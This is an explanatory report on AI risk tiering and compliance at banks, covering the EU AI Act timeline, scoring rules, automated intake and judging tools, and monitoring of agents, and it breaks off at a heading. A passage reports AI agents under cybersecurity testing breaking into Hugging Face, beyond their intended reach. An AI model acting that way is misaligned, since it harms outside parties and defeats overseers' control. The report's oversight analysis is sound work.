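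In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so further delays to the standards would not move the deadlines automatically. The bans have applied since February 2025. The transparency duties have applied since August 2026, with a short transition for some generative systems. National Law Review adds that the Omnibus extended the bans to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery.

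A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using the CV tool in November 2027 might therefore escape duties that apply to a competitor whose supplier launches a similar tool a month later, even though the risk to applicants would be the same. A company that based its tiers only on a system's legal status under the Act would give the older tool too little review.

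### Thresholds for models

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service. General-purpose models include the large language models on which companies build many different products. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one later.

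The companies that develop the most capable models sort them in a similar way. They set capability thresholds in advance, test each new model against them and add safeguards when a model crosses one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical.

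A model's level under such a scheme is a poor substitute for the tier of a deployment. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack may be used at the bank to summarise meetings, where its main failing is attributing remarks to the wrong person. A small, unremarkable model can rank CVs in a way that disadvantages women, and testing its knowledge of biology or computer security would not reveal that problem.

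A bank still has reason to record the level. If its supplier replaces one model with a much more capable one, the bank's use stays the same but more can go wrong, particularly if the tool can run code or reach other systems. CNA reported that US regulators were trying in June to find out how banks were coping with Mythos, an Anthropic model that security experts consider a challenge to banks' older technology. The bank can use a capability threshold as a prompt to review the deployment again.

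### Scoring the CV tool

Many organisations score each deployment on several factors because this is more systematic than comparing it with examples. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists nine factors that a bank could consider under the OCC's framework, including reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity and the scope of a system's permissions. The OCC does not combine these factors into a single score, so a bank that wants one must choose its own rule for combining them, and that choice can change the tier.

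Suppose the bank scores the CV tool from 1 to 5 on four factors, with these invented scores:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the person | 5 | A wrong ranking can cost someone a job |
| Autonomy | 2 | A recruiter chooses whom to interview |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | CVs contain personal details |
| Reach | 1 | The bank has few vacancies |

The four scores total 11, so their mean is 2.75. If the bank uses the mean and the high tier starts above 3.5, the tool is medium-risk. If the bank uses the worst score, which is 5, the tool is high-risk. EU rules would ordinarily also classify it as high-risk, because it ranks people for recruitment.

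The average is low because good scores offset bad ones. Having few vacancies limits how many applicants are harmed, but it doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last. Averaging can also hide a large change in the tool. If the bank removed the recruiter and let the software reject people by itself, autonomy would rise from 2 to 5. The total would then be 14 and the mean exactly 3.5, which is still not above the line, so the tool would remain medium-risk.

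Averaging the scores means that a more thorough questionnaire can make a single severe danger harder to see. A deployment that scores 5 on one factor and 1 on the rest has a mean of 2 with four equally weighted factors, but only 1.44 with nine. Averaging also assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, although the difference between an inconvenience and a lost career may be much greater than one point suggests.

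Giving harm more weight helps only up to a point. For the CV tool to reach the high tier, harm would need more than three times the weight of each other factor. If the other three factors all scored 1, it would need more than five times the weight. The bank would then be choosing weights to produce the tiers it already believed were right.

Averages have some merit because expert time is limited. A company might do more good by examining a moderately harmful system that affects a million customers than a severely harmful one that affects twelve people. But it can use reach to decide how soon an expert looks at a case, or for how long, without using it to decide whether an expert looks at all. This distinction matters under the proposal to automate low- and medium-risk reviews, because a medium rating may mean that no expert reviews the CV tool.

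Using the worst score for everything creates the opposite problem, because it rates too many deployments as high-risk. Suppose each factor has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 4 or 5, independently of the others, and either score makes a deployment high-risk. About 34 per cent of deployments would then be high-risk with four factors, and about 61 per cent with nine. Real factors tend to rise together, so the actual shares would probably be lower. But BCG's lane for high or novel risks has room for only 5 to 15 per cent of requests, so a queue for expert review would form again.

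Override rules are a compromise in which the bank keeps the average for ordinary cases but lists conditions that put a deployment in the high tier whatever its average. The list might include a 5 for harm to the person, a use in Annex III that does not qualify for the exemption, or the power to move money without approval. The CV tool meets the first two conditions, so it becomes high-risk. A meeting summariser with a 5 for data sensitivity would not meet any of them, and the bank would have to decide whether to add a condition for confidential meetings. A separate rule would stop prohibited uses altogether.

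Overrides are easier to check than weights, because a reviewer can decide whether a condition is met without debating exact numbers. They also make a product team's description more important. A team that calls its product a "document organiser" may never be asked about recruitment, whether it chose the words to avoid review or thinks of the product that way. The risk of missing an override is greater if a language model assigns the tier from the description alone.

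Scorers can also misjudge the factors themselves. The CV tool got a 2 for autonomy because a recruiter chooses whom to interview. But if 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the tool has in effect decided the other 180 cases. For those applicants, autonomy is closer to 5. Two careful people could read the same description and give these different scores without misunderstanding the software. To choose between the scores, somebody has to find out how the bank's recruiters work.

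### What the system can reach

The four factors also leave out what a tool is connected to, and an incident in July 2026 suggests that this omission is serious. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, mentions the breach among the events that intensified debate over AI oversight.

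Reuters does not present the incident as a lesson in risk tiering, so this analysis is an inference. An internal test has no customers and makes no business decisions. If its designers also believed it was sealed off, they might have scored it 1 each for harm, data sensitivity and reach, and 5 for autonomy, which gives a mean of 2. Those scores would have been accurate for the test as intended but not for the test that ran, because the agents could reach an outside company. Using the worst score instead of the mean would have put the test in the high tier, but only because the agents were autonomous, so a properly isolated test would have been rated high too.

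The incident involved very capable agents working on a computer security task, and an ordinary meeting summariser is unlikely to behave like them. The incident also fits poorly with the OCC's advice to put less emphasis on technical sophistication, because a weaker model with the same connections might never have reached Hugging Face. For agents at least, a sensible tier would reflect both the model's capabilities and what its connections let it affect, since either can look harmless on its own.

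Bank regulators have started asking whether tools can access or infer data beyond their authorised limits, CNA reports. By October, according to the Khaleej Times, they were asking what prevents agents from exceeding their authority and how a bank could shut them down. A product team can answer such questions sincerely but incorrectly. For the CV tool, the bank would need to check the account the software runs under. If that account can also open payroll records or send email to applicants, the tool can do more damage than its stated purpose suggests, and the recruiter who asked for it may not know this.

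## Automated intake: assigning and revising the tier

The recruiter who wants the CV-ranking tool writes the first description of it, and an automated intake system has to start from that description. A full system works in five steps. The team describes how it will use the tool, and the system then fills in a questionnaire, matches the use to a list of risks, proposes a tier with reasons and asks for any facts it lacks. A mistake in an early step carries through to the tier.

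### From a description to a list of risks

IBM has published open-source software for the early steps. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue that groups AI risks by whether they arise in a model's inputs, while it runs, in its outputs, or outside the technology. The entry for hallucination, for example, explains what it is and why it matters, and links to the matching entries in other catalogues, one of which calls it "confabulation". The companion software, Risk Atlas Nexus, stores these links in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the relations between them. A company can follow the links from a risk to detection tools and recommended safeguards, and can add its own risks and questionnaires.

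This software uses language models to help draft answers to compliance questionnaires and to determine which risks in the catalogue apply to a given use. Bagehorn and colleagues expect companies to automate most of this work, with people giving feedback and sign-off "only when necessary", although they still consider human oversight essential for compliance and auditing. They do not report how often the software picks the right risks.

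*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) builds on this software with a chain of AI agents. Suppose the recruiter types "rank applicants' CVs against the job description". The first agent uses this text to answer a standard set of questions, such as what task the AI performs and who will use it. The second agent lists the risks that each answer suggests, and the software merges the lists. The recruiter then sees the answers and the risks and can correct either. If she changes an answer, the second agent runs again.

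One sentence contains few facts, so the first agent has to infer the rest. It might reasonably answer that the users are recruiters, and the recruiter can add that two outside agencies will also use the tool. But she cannot correct an answer she doesn't know is wrong, such as one about whether the software's account can open payroll records.

Tirupathi and colleagues used a language model to score ten recorded runs of the system against reference runs they had prepared by hand. The average score was 0.96, and the score for succeeding three times in a row was 0.87. The test covered only one use, handling customer complaints, so it is weak evidence that the agents would find the right risks for a CV tool. Tirupathi and colleagues warn that the system is not guaranteed to find every risk, which matters most if no person checks its work. They also leave rating the severity of risks to future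 work, so GAF-Guard produces only a list of risks, and something else has to turn that list into a tier.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) provides some separate evidence on matching text to risks. A language model sorted risks from an existing repository into seven categories and agreed with the human labels 83 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were arguable, because a risk such as misinformation can overlap with discrimination. The test only covered risks that somebody had already written down, whereas an intake tool has to identify that a CV ranker might disadvantage women even when the recruiter hasn't mentioned it.

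### Proposing the tier

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs and Ben-Gurion University, reports an early test of whether a language model can assign a legal risk class. GPT-4 generated 138 uses of facial recognition and classified 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low-risk under the EU's AI Act. Three compliance experts then rated each use, and the majority agreed with GPT-4 on 94.5 per cent of them.

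That figure probably overstates how well GPT-4 did. The experts saw GPT-4's label and its reasons before giving their own view, and Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some may have gone along with the label. The experts agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of them came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. One of the three attention checks was a prohibited use with a false "low risk" label, but participants had to pass only two, so somebody could miss the false label and still count as an expert.

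In some of the disagreements, the experts thought GPT-4 had rated the use too low. One was a bank checking customers' identity during transactions, which GPT-4 called limited or low-risk. Another was a robot that detects people to avoid hitting them, which two of the experts considered high-risk because a malfunction could injure someone. An error rate of 5.5 per cent comes to seven or eight uses. If all of them were high-risk uses that GPT-4 had rated low, it would have under-tiered about a tenth of the high-risk uses, a much higher error rate than the overall figure of 94.5 per cent suggests.

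GPT-4's labeling method would also cause trouble at a bank. It was told to expand each short use into a description of a hypothetical system, then to classify that system as prohibited or high-risk or, "otherwise", as limited or low-risk. This suited ExploreGen, which is meant for brainstorming, but in a real intake process the model would be classifying a system it had partly made up, and a missing fact would tend to push the case into the lowest class. Unlike the experts, GPT-4 had no option to answer that it had too little information. Minimal risk is a residual category in the law too, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes, but a lawyer can establish the facts before applying it. An intake tool that lacks facts should request them from the team and withhold the tier until it gets an answer.

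*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with results for each class. One language model wrote 339 short scenarios, and a second, smaller model was given the relevant articles of the Act and classified them.

| Correct class | Scenarios | Share the tool labelled correctly | Share of the tool's labels in this class that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
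| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The tool mislabelled 12 per cent of the high-risk scenarios, or about ten. It may have rated some of those "prohibited", so it rated at most 12 per cent too low. It also mislabelled about eight prohibited scenarios, all of them too low because prohibited is the top class. The tool was very cautious about rating scenarios minimal. The percentages imply that it did so for only about 30 scenarios, one of them wrongly, and rated about 70 harmless ones too high.

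How dangerous these mistakes are depends on which classes skip expert review. If only cases the tool labels minimal skipped it, about one scenario would wrongly get through, but experts would still have to review more than two-thirds of the truly minimal scenarios. If cases labeled limited skipped review too, up to 18 of the 156 prohibited or high-risk scenarios would get through.

Davvetas and colleagues present this more as a demonstration of their dataset than as an evaluation, and the scenarios are probably easier than real requests. The first model used the text of the law to write each scenario to fit an assigned class, which then served as the correct answer. A real team would not describe its product as a "subconscious influence engine", as one of the prohibited scenarios does. Davvetas and colleagues add that legal experts still need to validate the dataset.

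Both tests used models well behind the best of late 2026. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested newer assistants, but on 110 legal questions about the Act rather than on cases to be tiered. The best of the eight assistants answered 90 per cent of the questions completely correctly, and the worst 63 per cent. Only two of the five assistants built specially for regulatory work consistently beat general-purpose models.

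The assistants most often failed a question about whether a system that only removes duplicate records is high-risk when it supports one of the Act's sensitive uses. The benchmark's answer was a clear "no", and assistants lost marks for "not necessarily". But the Act's exemption for narrow tasks does not cover systems that profile people, so "not necessarily" is defensible and arguably the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy, accept that the marking may partly reflect the question-writer's preference. A company that tests an AI reviewer against its own experts' past ratings will face the same problem, because some of the tool's apparent errors will be the experts' errors.

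### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a company tests two tools on 1,000 past deployments, 50 of them high-risk. The first tool never labels anything high-risk, so it scores 95 per cent for accuracy but misses all 50 cases that most need an expert. The second tool catches 48 of the 50 but raises false alarms on 100 of the others, so it scores 89.8 per cent. The false alarms waste expert time, but the company can see and count them, whereas it won't notice a high-risk case in a low tier until someone looks for it.

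Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Davvetas and colleagues' tool classified 71 per cent of their scenarios correctly. If requests came in roughly the proportions BCG expects (75 per cent minimal, 20 per cent limited and 5 per cent high-risk), the tool would get only about 44 per cent right, because it does poorly on minimal cases. This estimate is approximate, since BCG's lanes do not match the Act's classes exactly. The tool would still mislabel 12 per cent of high-risk requests.

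A company should measure the share of high-risk cases that the tool rates too low, but measuring it well takes many such cases. If a tool makes no such mistake in 50 high-risk cases, its true error rate on them could still be nearly 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 high-risk cases without a mistake. A company that receives five a month would need five years to collect them, and by then the tool would probably be running on a different model.

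### What the team leaves out

A tool can classify a description correctly and still assign the wrong tier if the description is wrong. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) show in *Self-Service or Not?* how easily this happens without dishonesty. They gave 78 employees of a global company an online tool for classifying their own AI systems under the Act, and watched 11 of them use it. The tool followed a fixed sequence of questions and did not use a language model.

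Many of the employees struggled with legal terms. "Safety component", a term used to decide whether a system is high-risk, has one meaning in the AI Act and another in EU machinery law, so an engineer who knew the machinery rules could misclassify a system without noticing. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for, which often led to a wrong classification. People whose systems were unfinished or had many functions found it hard to answer at all.

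Of the 67 who used the tool unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, but only six clicked for an expert's contact details. An intake tool therefore cannot rely on confused people to ask for help. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend explaining the tool's terms with examples and including direct questions about a system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight. A language model could also generate a follow-up question for the recruiter, such as what happens to applicants whose CVs nobody opens.

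Schnitzer and colleagues studied honest mistakes, but a team that wants a quick approval can also leave out the outside agencies on purpose, or write that the CV tool "supports" recruiters without mentioning that it ranks people. Automation may make this easier. If the tool returns "high" within ten seconds, the team can reword the form and try again until the answer changes, whereas a human reviewer would remember the first version. Saving every version and showing the changes to a reviewer would be a simple safeguard, and would also help against the separate danger of text written specifically to sway the tool.

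### Checking the description

The most direct check is to read the software's settings. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes an inventory of AI agents at banks that is filled in automatically by scanning each agent's configuration files. The scan records which model the agent uses, which tools it can call, which other agents it depends on, and a fingerprint of its instructions that changes if anyone edits them. It runs on a schedule and whenever developers change the files. If an agent depends on something that is not in the inventory, a person has to look at it before the agent gets approval.

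The scanner works only if every team keeps its configuration in a form it can read and security staff give it access. It works poorly for bought products. The bank could read the permissions of the account that its CV tool runs under, but not the code, which the supplier keeps. Settings also show only what a tool can do. They might show that it can reject applicants, but not that recruiters read only the top 20 CVs.

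Logs can fill that gap by recording what the tool and its users did. Narayanan and Nagaraj want a log that records the stated reasoning, tools used and output of every agent run, and that nobody can alter unnoticed. They suggest keeping it for as long as the bank keeps its other model records, typically seven years. Storage costs money, and a CV tool's log would contain seven years of reasoning about people the bank turned down, which is a privacy risk. Somebody also has to compare the log with the form. Logs exist only once the tool is running, so the bank can use them to correct a tier but not to set the first one, unless it runs a pilot.

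Penalties are easy to write into a policy, but they deter lying only if checks are likely to catch it. Suppose a low tier saves a team six weeks and the bank catches one false description in ten. A team that cared only about speed would still gain by lying unless getting caught delayed it by more than a year. Penalties that harsh would also fall on people who had misread "safety component", and could drive teams back to unsanctioned tools, as slow reviews did at FinCo. A bank would do better to reserve penalties for clear concealment, such as a form that omits a permission the team had requested, and to treat a misunderstood legal term as a fault in the form.

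### Changes that should reopen a tier

Even a correct tier applies only to the deployment that the team described. Five kinds of change should make the bank reconsider it.

| Change | Example for the CV tool | How monitoring could detect it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Managers start using it for promotions | Access records; alerts for requests outside the stated purpose | People who share an account |
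| Data | The tool starts reading applicants' social media | Scans of its data connections | Text that recruiters paste in by hand |
| Tools | It gains permission to email applicants | Comparison of current permissions with the inventory | Functions the supplier adds on its own servers |
| Model version | The supplier switches to a newer model | Regular automated checks of the version number | Changes made under the same number |
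| Autonomy | Recruiters stop reading low-ranked CVs | Records of which CVs people open | CVs that people open but do not read |

GAF-Guard includes a monitor that detects requests outside the declared use. In one version, a language model scores how relevant each request is to that use, and the software compares a running average of the scores with a threshold. This version was right 86 per cent of the time on invented requests about software development. When Tirupathi and colleagues asked a model whether each request was relevant, without giving it examples or scoring instructions, it accepted all of them. The running average prevents one odd request from raising an alarm, but it could hide a few managers who use the CV tool for promotions while hundreds of recruiters use it normally.

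Narayanan and Nagaraj check an agent's model version hourly in their top tier, daily in the middle tier and weekly in the bottom one. This saves effort but makes an early mistake worse, because an agent put in the bottom tier when it belongs in the top one gets the fewest checks that might reveal the error.

A change in autonomy is probably the hardest to detect, and it can have the largest effect. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate an agent's risk score from three things:

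score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools score adds points for each tool, from half a point for one that only reads internal data to five points for one that does something irreversible. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tools score at 20 so that an agent with dozens of harmless tools doesn't end up in the top tier. An agent enters the middle tier at an overall score of 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

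An agent with the maximum impact of 10 and four tools for sending wire transfers could fall into any of the three tiers without a change to its model or tools. If a person must approve every transfer, its autonomy is 1 and its score is 14, which puts it in the bottom tier with the dashboards. If transfers go through after a delay unless somebody stops them, its autonomy is 2 and its score is 20, which is the middle tier. If nobody reviews routine transfers, its autonomy is 4 and its score is 32, which is the top tier. If the approver starts approving transfers without reading them, the only evidence would be in the bank's records, for example approvals that take two seconds each.

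After detecting a change, the bank still has to work out what it means. Two of the questions that Virgolin and colleagues' assistants failed most often were about changes. In one, a company wanted to put a high-risk system to a new, harmless use, and the assistants' typical error was to tell it to keep logs it did not need. In the other, a contractor adapted a supplier's system and sold it under its own brand, and the assistants tended to leave out some of the contractor's duties. A tool that reopens tiers automatically might therefore be better at noticing changes than at judging them.

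### Risk passing between connected agents

A deployment can also become riskier without changing itself if something it relies on fails. For example, the five lending models that share one forecast of house prices all become riskier if that forecast fails. Narayanan and Nagaraj extend the idea to AI agents that use each other's output, and call the approach recursive governance.

They draw the inventory as a network in which an arrow runs from each agent to the agents that use its output. If an agent fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. It also raises each blocked agent's risk score by 15 points for every failed agent before it in the chain and by 5 for every blocked one. The higher score shows staff how badly the failure affects an agent, but it doesn't change the agent's tier, which depends only on the agent's own design.

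In Narayanan and Nagaraj's example, a bank has 17 agents and the one that manages trade execution fails. Six others stop and ten keep running. One of the six is a minor agent that formats reports. Its score rises from 4.8 to 29.8 because it depends on one failed agent and two blocked ones, so a reviewer who read only its file would have found nothing wrong with it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also watch for changes in how an agent reasons. The software converts the agent's recent written reasoning into numbers and compares them with the average for a set of approved examples. A moderate difference sends the case to a person, and a large one suspends the agent and everything that depends on it. They treat a difference as only a warning sign, since a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

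The approach would take a lot of staff time. When a supplier releases a new model version, the bank must suspend the agents that use it, collect new examples of their reasoning and have people check at least a tenth of them, with a minimum of 50 for each top-tier agent and 20 for each middle-tier one. A bank with five top-tier and 40 middle-tier agents on the same model would have to check at least 1,050 examples before it could use them all again.

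Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the method only in a simulation, with no real deployments and no language model running. They made one agent fail and used artificial numbers in place of its reasoning. The simulation blocked the six agents that depended on the failed one and no others, but the blocking rule guarantees that result. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning they had altered and none of the other ten, though the alteration was large. The simulation also assumed that the map of connections was complete. At a real bank, one agent might read a spreadsheet that another produces without either team having declared the link, and the first agent would keep running after the second failed.

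## Automated drafting, testing and compliance checks

Once a deployment has a tier, somebody has to assemble the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. For the CV-ranking tool, this means writing technical documentation, running tests, and comparing both with the bank's rules and the EU's AI Act. Software can attempt nearly all of this work, but it saves little time if a person has to redo each task to check the result. It therefore helps to sort the tasks by how a person can check them.

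| Task | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical error | Cheapest reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying fixed rules | Files, dates, test scores | Software compares each item with a written condition | Pass or fail | An irrelevant file passes because it exists | Run the rules on a few files with known faults |
| Drafting from records | Design notes, logs, settings, contracts | A language model arranges the facts under set headings | Draft documentation | An unsupported claim or a missing fact | Link each claim to its record and have the team read the draft |
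| Running standard tests | The system, test data, a script | Software feeds in the data and scores the answers | Scores and logs | The test data do not resemble real use | Rerun the script, and have an expert approve the choice of test |
| Judging evidence | The file and the text of a requirement | A language model compares them and explains its view | A rating with reasons | A weak account gets a good rating | Experts rate a random sample before they see the tool's ratings |

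### Fixed rules

A fixed rule might require the CV tool's file to contain a test report that is newer than the latest software update and shows an error rate below 5 per cent. Ordinary software can check both conditions, gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to rerun. Using a language model here would only add a chance of misreading the error rate.

Compliance rules are harder to write than to apply. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so somebody has to decide, for example, that a 5 per cent error rate is appropriate for ranking CVs. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) makes such decisions for the Act's technical requirements and turns them into 43 criteria that software can check. It argues that nobody can verify the Act's open-ended standards without first expressing them as explicit numbers. It states every threshold, so a company that disagrees with one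 can see it and change it. A language model that judges accuracy to be "appropriate" also applies a threshold, but one that nobody can look up.

The 43 checks reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. That comparison covered only two AI systems, too few to show that a bank would save as much across its whole inventory. The checks also depend on one reading of the law, which regulators may not share. They test fairness with eight measurable proxies and will miss any bias those proxies don't measure, so a system that passes them all has met only a minimum standard.

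### Drafting from records

Much of the documentation the AI Act requires for a high-risk system consists of facts the company already has, such as the system's purpose, its design and the data behind it. A language model can collect these from design notes and contracts into a draft much faster than a person can. If each claim in the draft links to its source, a reader can follow the links to find unsupported claims and invented evidence. Software can also check that every number in the draft appears in the cited record.

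Omissions are harder to spot because there is no link to follow. Suppose the design notes mention the two outside agencies that also use the CV tool, and the draft leaves them out. Every sentence in the draft may be correct and well sourced, yet the file will mislead anyone who relies on it. One easy safeguard is a list of the records the draft did not use, which the team can skim for anything important.

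A correct draft can also go out of date. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models under the AI Act, notes that staff write release documentation after an evaluation. If they then repeat or update the evaluation, the filed document may no longer match it. A bank can prevent this with a fixed rule that rejects any figure without the reference number of the latest test run.

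### Running standard tests

A script can run a thousand test questions overnight, but somebody has to decide which questions to run, and some requirements have no standard test. *VERA* reports that COMPL-AI, a framework that interprets the AI Act in technical terms, divides the Act into 18 requirements and links only 12 of them to public benchmarks. Researchers have not agreed on a technical definition of explainability.

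A model's good benchmark score also leaves much of the deployment untested. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a position paper about language models in finance, accepts benchmarks for comparing models and for initial screening. But it argues that a bank must validate the whole system, using expert review and an examination of the steps the system took as well as scores. For example, the model inside the CV tool might do very well on a public reading test while the software around it cuts off every CV after two pages. The tool would then miss the early experience of applicants with long careers, and the model's score would not reflect this.

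### Agents that validate models

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), of the card company Discover Financial Services, tried to automate most of a bank's validation work. They built one crew of AI agents to develop financial models and another to validate them. They used three public Kaggle datasets on card fraud, card approvals and loan defaults.

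In the validation crew, one agent compared the model's documentation with a modelling guide. Another rebuilt the model with the same settings to see whether the results matched. A third assessed whether the design made sense, and a fourth altered the test data to see how the model performed. Another agent wrote the report, and a "judge" agent reviewed the others' work and advised a human expert, who directed each step.

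When an agent randomly changed the inputs to the fraud model, the share of its fraud alerts that were correct fell from 97.6 to 54.1 per cent. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, because 99.83 per cent of the transactions were legitimate. The model would therefore have passed a fixed rule based only on accuracy. The loan model's accuracy fell further on altered data, from 93.4 to 79.1 per cent.

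These results show that agents can run useful tests, but they provide little evidence of how well agents validate models compared with people. Okpala and colleagues compared the modelling crew's work with solutions by Kaggle users and with software that builds models automatically. They had no such baseline for the validation crew, so its agreement with human validators is unknown. The documents were synthetic too, since the modelling crew wrote the documentation and AI generated the modelling guide. The researchers checked the agents' code and outputs themselves and found them consistent and accurate.

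Even so, the published paper contains an inconsistency. It labels the majority class in the loan data, about 78 per cent of the loans, as defaults. The model found only 72.4 per cent of the defaults. If 78 per cent of the loans had defaulted, the missed defaults alone would have limited its accuracy to about 78 per cent, well below the reported 93.4 per cent. The scores are consistent with a default rate of 22 per cent, so the labels are probably reversed. A short program that checks whether reported scores are arithmetically possible would have caught this.

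The card approval model scored about 99.9 per cent, and Okpala and colleagues interpret its stability on altered data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well. That may be right, but an experienced validator would first check whether the input data somehow contained the answer. Rebuilding the model would not settle the question, because a copy trained on the same data would have any such flaw too.

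*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) makes a different criticism of the study, that it did not compare the validation crew with a fixed workflow that uses no language model. Scripts alone can rebuild a model and alter its data, so some of what looks like the agents' contribution may come from ordinary automation. The paper proposes keeping the fixed workflow running as a fallback and a comparison, and authorising agents one task at a time. A bank that did this could see whether an agent finds faults that the scripts miss.

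### Judging documents against the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how well language models judge evidence. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including some for hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the AI Act, such as the one on human oversight. They steered a third towards compliance and the rest towards subtle violations.

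Six people with legal training, some of them students and some qualified lawyers, provided the expert baseline. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten language models did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the middle one of the three human ratings. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | Same rating | Rated too high | Rated too low |
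|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

The kappa is weighted, so large differences between ratings count more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven of the 120 excerpts, while o3 mini rated 65 too high. Some of those errors would be harmless, since a 2 in place of a 1 still indicates a probable violation, but a model that overrates this often would tend to let weak files through.

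Asking GPT-4o for "harsh" ratings cut its average excess from 0.46 to 0.13 points but also lowered its agreement with the experts from 0.775 to 0.722. It apparently became stricter with excerpts that didn't warrant it as well as those that did. Withholding the text of the Act reduced agreement even more, to 0.654, so a company should give the tool the full wording of each requirement.

The experts often disagreed. Their agreement on a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Two of the six experts were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. One credit scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark takes the middle rating as the right answer, so a model that rated this excerpt 5 would be marked correct, even if the expert who gave it a 1 had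 noticed a serious flaw that the other two missed.

Marino and colleagues also used 60 excerpts to test whether a model could replace one of the human experts as a rater. A model passed if its ratings agreed with those of the remaining experts at least about as well as the replaced expert's did. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

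The larger problem is that the documents were meant to describe each flaw openly, which a real product team may not do. The experts found them plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but the instructions for writing them excluded violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. AIReg-Bench therefore tests whether a model can recognise a violation in an honest and fairly complete document, which is easier than working out what an incomplete one omits. The models also had to judge each excerpt in one attempt, whereas compliance staff the researchers interviewed described a back-and-forth with the people who built the system.

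### One requirement, worked through

Suppose the bank requires evidence that "performance was tested on the affected groups". In a short report, the team behind the CV tool writes that it ran the tool on 200 applications for a past vacancy, 80 from women and 120 from men. Scores averaged 71 for women and 72 for men.

The report passes four checks that a fixed rule can make: it exists, it covers the current version of the tool, each listed group has at least 50 people, and the average scores differ by less than two points.

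A language model can compare the report with the rest of the file. If the file mentions that recruiters read only the top 20 CVs, a good model might point out that average scores matter less than who reaches the top 20. It might also notice that the report contains nothing about age, even though one of the outside agencies specialises in older applicants. It could then draft a request for the missing results. It could not raise either point if the file left out those details.

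The team replies that the top 20 contained 4 women and 16 men. Software can calculate that 5 per cent of the women and about 13 per cent of the men reached a recruiter, but an expert has to interpret the difference. Even if the ranking had nothing to do with sex, four or fewer women would reach the top 20 roughly one time in twenty, so a single vacancy is weak evidence of bias. The expert might ask for results from ten more vacancies before deciding.

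The expert also has to settle what the requirement means. Affected groups could include disabled applicants, about whom the bank may have no data. "Performance" could mean agreement with past recruiters' choices, but if those recruiters favoured men, a tool that copied them would look accurate. Somebody must also decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, which depends on both law and values. A language model can set out the arguments, but the bank needs a person with the authority to choose and be accountable for the choice.

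Once the expert has chosen the groups, the measure and the limit, the bank can write them as fixed rules and apply them to every new version of the CV tool. The next review then needs much less expert time. The rules would no longer be adequate if managers started using the tool for promotions, because the affected people and the harm would both be different.

### What to delegate

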